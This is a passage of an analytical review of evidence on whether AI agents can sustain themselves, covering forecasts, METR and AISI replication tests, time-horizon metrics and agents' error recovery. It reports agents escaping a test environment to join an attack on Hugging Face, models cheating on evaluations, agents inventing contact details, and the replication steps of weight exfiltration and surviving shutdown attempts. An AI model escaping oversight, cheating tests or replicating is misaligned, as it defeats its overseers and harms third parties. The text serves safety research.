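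Patel also rejects the common explanation that AI revenue is low because any new technology takes time to spread. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already done the job well. So he treats low revenue as a sign of missing abilities. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below what human-like ability would bring.

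That gap has shrunk quickly. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together were on track to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. Against, say, $20 trillion in wages, the gap would then be two orders of magnitude. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and significant progress on continual learning. The revenue seems to be arriving years early and without that progress, so models could evidently become much more useful without the ability he considers most important.

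Revenue is a crude measure of usefulness, however. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI completes METR's tasks for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost. At such prices, revenue greatly understates the work done. But Patel made an exception for programming from the start, and agents remain poor at much other work. AA-Briefcase, a new test, gives models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of messy files and stakeholders who want different things. The best model fully completed a task only about 3 per cent of the time. Wiblin adds that no existing test measures whether agents are improving faster at messy work or at clean, checkable work. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the gap Patel sees between how impressive agents are and how useful they are is closing.

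Patel was also pessimistic about reinforcement learning. Training on text had improved models very predictably as companies spent more on it, but he saw no such public trend for reinforcement learning. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that its total computing would have to grow about a millionfold to produce a gain the size of a new GPT generation. But according to Wiblin, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, was still rising in mid-2026 at two to three times its pace before September 2024.

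Patel's view is hard to refute from one year to the next because he openly defends revising his criteria as models improve. He says that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work, and he expects to find in 2030 that something else is missing. But he has committed to some tests. He defines artificial general intelligence as, roughly, the ability to automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs completely, and he thinks that would bring in trillions of dollars a year. In his June essay, Patel (2025) also doubted a forecast by two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that an agent would reliably do a person's taxes by the end of 2026, which is earlier than the date in his own tax bet. The most direct evidence against his argument would be AI companies ceasing to buy practice environments because their models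 had begun to learn unfamiliar work by themselves.

### When a working prototype is not enough

Timothy B. Lee bases his doubts on his reporting about machines that already work. In Cotra and Lee's debate, he recalls a visit six years earlier to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. He wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed any major technological breakthrough. He suspects the engineers had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, the robots still needed some human labour, and the margins were too thin to pay for it all.

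Lee draws a similar lesson from Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99 per cent, but it proved very hard to predict when the software would get there. The technology now basically works, but Waymo still needs years to build enough cars and win regulators' approval. Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go. He expects that, even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, producing hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones will take another 10 to 20 years. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never arrives.

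These numbers have little to do with Lee's view of AI's cognitive abilities. Cotra reminded him during the debate that he had said he wouldn't be surprised if the cognitive abilities for self-sufficient AI arrived within ten years. He thinks AI will be short of bodies. The closest he comes to a cognitive objection is about the tacit knowledge needed to repair machines. He suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks but still need people because equipment breaks, and that the people who can fix it at night have very specific knowledge.

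LeCun points out that household robots and level-five self-driving cars are still missing. This fits Lee's view, but one year of evidence can hardly test a forecast with a median of 50 years. Most of the obstacles Lee describes would not stop an agent that relies on the human economy, but thin profit margins might. Starship's robots worked but were not very profitable, and an agent that pays for its own computing has to make a profit.

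Lee says he would see a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. He would also watch how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought very few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra disagrees with this test because she would also count specialised machines.

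## What evaluators conclude from testing

Evaluators give agents tasks and report which ones the agents finish. They have published several lists of weaknesses since 2023, but they have not identified a single missing skill that explains why agents cannot yet sustain themselves. One evaluator, METR, is a research nonprofit that Beth Barnes formed in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government.

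Some evaluators also hold strong views about dates. Cotra helped lead METR's 2026 assessment of four AI companies, and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated the gaps for *AI 2027*, now writes for METR. METR's evaluations are narrower than such forecasts and aim to find out what agents can do at a particular time.

### Nine successes in 48 attempts

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents, made by adding simple scaffolds to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, to see how near such agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", an ability close to self-sustaining autonomy. An agent with this ability could make money, buy computing with it, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy failed.

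Kinniment and colleagues tested the agents on 12 tasks that they were fairly confident any self-replicating agent could mostly or entirely do. An agent that failed these tasks was therefore a long way from replicating, but passing them did not show that an agent could replicate.

The four agents fully completed a task in nine of 48 attempts. All four found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a rented server.

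Many of the failures were crude. One agent ended more than half of its unfinished tasks repeating the same steps in a loop. Agents invented names and email addresses when they could not find real ones, and they mistook bugs in their own code for incorrect login details. One agent, which had to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash, guessed where the program was, wrote a script based on the guess, and tried to test the script by stopping the program. If the real scaffold had been running on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down.

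Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents they tested were far from able to replicate. They warned against taking reassurance from this result, because somebody else could build a better agent from the same model with a better scaffold or some extra training. Their one piece of evidence was that the public version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed at making it helpful and harmless. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version could also take in less text at a time.

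The 2023 paper also explained why the ability deserved special attention. If a system could make many copies of itself outside human control, it would be much harder to predict what those copies might achieve over years of running. In 2024 METR returned to the subject with an analysis of rogue replication that gave reasons for and against a dedicated danger threshold.

### Passing the parts

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, setting up on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The researchers tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, passed 15 of the 20 families, or 9 counting only the hardest version of each.

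These scores are less impressive than they look because of what counted as a pass. The agent needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, the threshold is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.07

An agent could therefore pass a family of tasks while failing about 93 per cent of its attempts. An agent writing a program can often make ten attempts, but an agent applying for a bank account might get only one.

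Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, even though the models succeeded at many of its components. The models struggled to pass financial firms' identity checks for new customers and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Both weaknesses would be serious problems for an agent that had to pay its own costs. Black and colleagues thought models could soon become able to self-replicate if they improved in these areas or had human help.

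### What agents could do in early 2026

In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents could complete tasks that would take human experts days (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed whether such agents could start a rogue deployment inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence.

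METR found that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's report, as quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

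METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. The agents did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, sums up the missing abilities as strategic judgment and reliability. METR's own summary does not list reliability separately, but its conclusion about robustness depends on it. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* (80,000 Hours, 2026) explains that an agent trying to avoid shutdown for weeks would have to get a long chain of steps right without one catastrophic mistake.

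METR's conclusion is only partly about self-sustaining autonomy, because a rogue deployment inside an AI company could run on the company's computers. An agent selling its work openly would have to cover its own costs, but it would need much less stealth if nobody was trying to shut it down. Strategic judgment is therefore probably the most important of the three weaknesses in METR's summary for an agent that has to support itself. In the one money-making test that 80,000 Hours describes, an agent with $5,000 and four days of internet access earned nothing in any of four runs.

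OpenAI reports similar weaknesses in its own agents, though it has reason to present them favourably. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of such tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents still struggled with research judgment, planning experiments and producing reliable results, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

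Forecasters who see few remaining gaps can point out that the tasks agents now fail are much harder than the ones they used to fail. A sceptic can point out that one of the weaknesses is old. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues reported that agents proposed implausible plans and did not adapt to setbacks, which looks like an early form of the poor strategic judgment that METR found three years later. The two sets of tests are too different to show how much this weakness has lessened.

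The tests also do not establish why agents remain weak at high-level strategy. Wiblin says nobody yet knows whether more of the current training will make them good at it, or whether that will take new data and methods. Evaluators can therefore agree with the sceptics about what agents do badly without accepting that these weaknesses reflect a deep limitation.

METR disclosed weaknesses in its pilot but stood by its conclusions. Any company could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also remove private information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

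### Whether the finding still holds

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" and tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026. It had not published a second assessment by late November.

METR's autumn publications were narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's November study of faster AI research covered only Anthropic, as The Indian Express noted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe.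 None of these publications shows whether agents can now keep a rogue deployment going against a company that is trying to stop it.

An attack in July suggests that the scale, at least, has grown. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing them and joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack with Redwood Research. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in this incident and several similar ones, it took at least several days for anyone to notice what the agents were doing. Agents don't have to survive an investigation until someone notices them, so the attack is stronger evidence of weak monitoring than of robustness.

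### Realistic tests and their limits

Evaluators treat an agent's ability to finish whole tasks in realistic conditions as the decisive evidence. Kinniment and colleagues built their tests because most benchmarks used short, self-contained problems, while the risk depends on how AI systems behave in the real world. AISI's replication results show that a model could pass most of the parts without being able to replicate. The weaknesses on long tasks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes support the same conclusion.

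A common objection is that such tests underestimate models, because a test shows what one agent did with one scaffold, and a more determined builder might get more out of the same model. Evaluators try to correct for this. In 2023, when a model refused a task, METR's staff rewrote the refusal as a willingness to proceed and let the agent continue, to measure its ability. In 2026 METR had much better access, including to the models' raw reasoning, and it says this let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

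This answers the objection fairly well for the models that METR examined, but those models are now out of date. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic alone finished training three more unreleased models between July and October. Tests also take a long time to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out what it would cost to find out how people perform on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people attempting each task, that is

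50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone had tested a single model. METR has also struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard.

Test results for some models are now also hard to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered neither figure robust. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

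More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. AISI has noted that it is hard to learn how capable a model is without putting it in a real-world environment. It therefore gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet, and the models took potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations. METR avoided this danger in 2023 by having staff intercept the agents' messages and play the recipients, but this method does not show whether an agent could deal with, for example, a suspicious bank.

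## Does growth in task length show that agents stay on course?

METR's chart of time horizons is the most widely cited evidence that agents can keep to a plan for longer than they used to. In 2020 the best models could complete only programming tasks that take a person a few seconds. By the spring of 2026 the best models about half the time completed tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. If so, a rising time horizon would mean that agents are getting better at staying on course. But agents might also finish longer tasks because they know more techniques or need fewer steps, and the chart alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

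### From human times to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR calculates it from a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the collection combines RE-Bench with a broader set of hard software tasks and small tasks that involve operating computer programs.

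According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish the tasks as quickly as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times, so it uses expert estimates or the times its testers took when they checked the task.

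Next METR connects the model to a scaffold, fixes obvious problems on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. Staff check the runs for cheating and change the scores where they find it. The runs produce about 1,000 results.

To turn them into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks to nearly 0 on very long ones. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve is

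P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the formula gives one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent time horizon:

t₈₀ = H × 4^(−1/k)

When k is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. A smaller k flattens the curve and makes that fraction smaller. The two horizons can therefore grow at different speeds, which matters a good deal for agents that must be dependable.

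### The series so far

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger collection of 228 tasks. The first four values below come from that release, and the last two are later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
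| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In the January data it had doubled about every three months since 2024. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months.

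The individual values are much less certain than the upward trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks, and changing the tasks raised it by more than half. For Opus 4.6, Lee gives a range of 5 to 66 hours and reports that METR's David Rein called the measurements "extremely noisy". The estimates are least certain for the longest horizons. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, METR has little basis for estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half, so METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable.

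Kinniment and colleagues extended the series on 20 November 2026 with a second task set, TH2, and reportedly found that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, says the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended. Models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

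### A constant rate of failure

How far a time horizon can be extended to longer jobs depends on why agents fail. In 2025 Toby Ord, the philosopher whose estimate of reinforcement learning's cost Patel cites, proposed a very simple answer. As in the calculation for the march of nines, the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant, but Ord counts it per minute of the time a person would need. An agent's chance of getting through a task then halves at regular intervals, as a radioactive sample does, and the interval is the 50 per cent time horizon:

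S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

A job that would take a person a working month, or 160 hours, lasts four half-lives for an agent with a horizon of 40 hours. The agent's chance of finishing halves with each half-life, so it is 1 in 16. To finish nine such jobs in ten, the agent would need a horizon of about 1,050 hours, more than six months of human work.

Ord's formula can be checked against reported 80 per cent horizons. Solving 2^(−t/H) = 0.8 gives t ≈ 0.32H, so an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours should have an 80 per cent horizon of about 5.2 hours. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. The true discrepancy is probably larger, because 16 hours is a lower bound on the model's 50 per cent horizon. If that horizon were 24 hours, the formula would give 7.7 hours.

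Opus 4.5 is a cleaner test because its horizon was well within the range METR could measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, both on the original tasks. Ord's formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes from the first figure, more than three times what METR found. Opus 4.5 therefore failed at short tasks far more often than a constant failure rate would imply.

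The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about one task in 32.

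Mixing easy and hard tasks bends the curve in the way needed to match METR's data. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of its tasks and 170 hours on the other half. Across all its tasks, its 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours, but its 80 per cent horizon is a little under 3 hours instead of the 5.2 hours that Ord's formula gives. The agent also does better than the formula on very long jobs, because it still finishes many of the easier ones. For a 160-hour job, its success rate is about 26 per cent, while the formula with H = 16 gives about 1 in 1,000.

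The figure of 1 in 16 for a month's work is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. With METR's own curve and a k of 1, the same agent would finish 1 in 5 such jobs, and with the flatter curve that fits Opus 4.5 it would finish about 3 in 10. All these figures extend a curve far beyond the tasks METR used to draw it. The mixture still matters in practice, because trying again is of little use on a job that an agent always fails. An agent that lived on its earnings would therefore do much better if it could tell which jobs suited it before accepting them.

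### A long task is not a long life

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person. People often take them to mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, which METR explicitly says is wrong. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write code in one go where a programmer would use trial and error, and they need to look up less. An agent might therefore finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. Another agent might run for three days on a task that would take a person an hour, and the length of its run would not count towards its horizon.

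METR also defines long tasks strictly. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

Most of a self-supporting agent's work would not look like that. A caterer can make a good living from jobs that take a few days each, without ever taking on a year-long project. An agent with a time horizon of a few hours could likewise sell one-hour programming jobs indefinitely, provided it was reliable enough at them. In this respect, the growth of time horizons beyond a day may matter less to self-sustaining autonomy than to the automation of AI research.

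The chart also leaves out most of what is hard about staying on course. METR starts each run in a fresh environment, with a goal and a stopping point, so no mistake can carry over from one task to the next. A caterer has to work out for herself what needs doing. She has to remember what she promised a customer last month, notice that the van's insurance is about to lapse, and keep enough money back for both. If an agent running a business like hers forgot a debt in its third week, it could lose its account in the tenth.

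### Objections to the chart

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that reliability is the main problem with these systems, and that a chart based on only 50 per cent success doesn't address it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that there was still plenty of room for improvement on METR's existing tasks at 80 per cent success, and more at 95 per cent.

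METR replies that it cannot measure a 99 per cent horizon well, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Since the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar, it expects a similar trend at higher levels. In recent models, the 50 and 80 per cent trends have matched only loosely. The Decoder noted that the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.5 was about the same as that of older models, even though its 50 per cent horizon was the longest METR had recorded. A few months later Mythos Preview raised the 80 per cent horizon from under half an hour to about four hours. The 80 per cent horizon has thus followed the 50 per cent horizon in jumps, and nobody has comparable data for the levels Marcus cares about most.

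Marcus also suspects that many recent gains come from tools such as code interpreters, checking programs and better scaffolds rather than larger models. He thinks this supports his view that language models need to be combined with conventional software. The source of the gains matters little to whether agents stay on course, because a self-sustaining agent could use the same tools, but it does matter what those tools can check. Failed software tests quickly put an agent back on course, and few other kinds of work provide such a signal.

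In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to both the tasks and the people who did them. Witkin calls the tasks contrived and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real ones. A program scores them, which limits how open-ended they can be. The agent never has to work with or compete against other agents, it seldom has to economise on a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins everything. An agent trying to support itself would face competitors, a shrinking budget and unforgiving customers all at once, so these omissions matter more for judging self-sustaining autonomy than for judging how well agents write code.

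METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than paid work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole work instead of running an automatic check. It also agrees with Lee that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. But it disagrees with Witkin about whether anything can be learned from the trend. Witkin thinks the benchmark is almost uninformative about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, while METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels.

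Those levels differ widely. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly close to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If the same ratio still applied to computer use, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes when clicking through a website. The ratio may well have shrunk since METR measured it, but AISI's agents failed on this sort of task, such as filling in a bank's application form.

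The same METR note reports that OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. One would expect models to fail more often at expensive jobs, since those should take longer, and the note does not explain the result. If the finding is general, an agent could in principle choose well-paid jobs that it can do, and the length of a job would be a poor guide to earnings.

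Witkin's second complaint is that METR based its human times on a small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled contractors, most of them from leading universities. It accepts that they probably take longer than a professional would, because they lack the background of someone already in the job. An agent with a two-hour horizon can therefore do what a new employee could do in two hours, which is less than the person who wrote the software could do in that time.

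*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons without treating each human time as exactly known. METR had counted only the people who succeeded, and including those who failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the testers as a group were slower or faster than a typical expert by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and could distort the trend as well as the horizons themselves.

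Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration in several measures is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have focused their training. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. The trend can therefore be real and steady but describe only the part of an agent's work that can be checked automatically.

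### The same kind of agent on real research tasks

Since September 2026, outsiders have been able to compare the chart with records from inside an AI company. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its agents' success on research tasks by task length. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

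These rates are much lower than the benchmark suggests. An agent with a horizon of 16 hours and a k of 1 should finish a three-hour task about 84 per cent of the time. For a rough comparison, we can place each of OpenAI's ranges at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's kind of curve through the two points. This gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, which is a doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than on the benchmark.

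By the same calculation, the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16 in seven months. OpenAI's agents had become much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either range. But the result fits the slow growth that Naam found in more of OpenAI's data. He estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini Argon.

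Naam compares these figures with the 80 per cent horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The implied horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about both AI's current abilities and their future growth.

Part of that gap was to be expected. Naam acknowledges that METR knew an expert in a particular field might do its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, their speed alone could explain a tenfold difference. That would leave a gap of between three- and fourfold, or about two doublings, which the agents would close in roughly eight months at the benchmark's pace. Naam replies that the gap is widening, and the nearly flat 80 per cent horizon supports him. If that horizon stays flat, a few more doublings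 on the benchmark will not produce agents that companies can leave alone with short jobs.

OpenAI's records are not a controlled test either. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, relays the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now hand over vaguer or harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which requests succeed. The only way to correct for this is to give successive models the same tasks, which would again be a benchmark.

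The breakdown by type of work is better evidence about coherence than the totals. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to the Russian report, they succeeded 72 per cent of the time at answering technical questions and 29 per cent of the time at building environments for training or testing models. TechRadar reports 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for research infrastructure. Success rates for the best and worst types of work differed by 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between shorter and longer tasks in October.

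If agents failed mainly because they lose track, task length should affect success more than the type of task does. But agents are good at monitoring runs, which can take many hours, perhaps because each check is simple and the instructions stay the same. Work on serving code often depends on understanding how a large existing system fits together, and a model may lack that knowledge from the start.

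### What longer tasks reveal about coherence

Some of the growth in time horizons must reflect better coherence. METR chooses tasks that can't be split into independent parts, and an agent that forgot its earlier attempts would keep repeating them, as one of METR's agents did in 2023. A model that completes half of the tasks that take people 16 hours can evidently follow a plan through some long programming tasks.

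It is harder to establish how much of the growth reflects coherence. METR says that agents take fewer actions than people do, so a model that writes a whole program correctly at the first attempt can finish a task that takes people two hours without having to stay on course for long. Its horizon would then rise because it had become a better programmer. GPT-5's results point the same way. An agent that drifted off course at random would succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others, but on two-thirds of the tasks GPT-5 got the same result nearly every time. That looks more like having or lacking a particular skill, though an agent might also lose track consistently on certain kinds of task.

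METR has since tried measuring agents on a project with no fixed end. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which a human researcher and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that amount, and the human above it. METR used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. In two years, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

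Six models then worked on the problem independently, each starting from a version that the volunteers had already heavily optimised, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of a person's time at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. The best agent was a better investment than a person only up to roughly that amount.

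METR has seen this pattern in other tests, where agents do small, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as the budget and difficulty grow. Agents losing direction on long projects could explain the pattern, but so could their running out of good ideas. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but that many weren't very original. METR considers its cost figures very uncertain, and even the human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

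A test of coherence alone would have to make the work longer without making it harder. An evaluator could choose jobs that an agent nearly always completes and have it do them in a row, with the same memory files and a single budget. An agent that completes 95 per cent of one-hour jobs should get through ten in a row about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6. If it managed only 30 per cent, then something left over from earlier jobs, such as a misleading note or an outdated instruction, would be causing the extra failures. METR's chart cannot show this, because METR counts a string of short jobs as a short task done many times. An agent that had to cover its own costs over a long period would most likely do so through a string of short jobs.

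## Whether agents notice and recover from their own mistakes

An agent can make many mistakes if it reliably repairs them, but otherwise it has to be nearly perfect, because each new job starts from whatever the earlier ones left behind. Several studies from 2026 look at what agents do after they make a mistake, and most of the results are poor. It is less clear whether agents mainly need better feedback from their surroundings, or whether they lack an ability and feedback only hides that gap.

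### One mistake, step by step

A wrong assumption from step 5 is usually still in the model's context at step 50, mixed in with things the agent has checked. By then the agent has also changed files or accounts based on that assumption, and those changes remain even if it later realises its mistake.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a typical case. They asked an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini to repair a software library that reads astronomical images and then to produce a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged. The agent had to leave them exactly as they were, because they tested whether the repaired library would still reject bad files. The run went like this:

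1. The agent repaired the library correctly.
2. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting.
3. Under that setting, the program overwrote the six damaged files with valid images.
4. The agent made six new damaged files. The library rejected them, as it should, but their contents did not match the originals.
5. The agent kept submitting its work and an automatic checker kept rejecting it, until the run ended with nine of the ten requirements met.

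The agent evidently noticed at step 4 that something was wrong with the files. By then the originals no longer existed.

### Looping, getting stuck, drifting and stopping early

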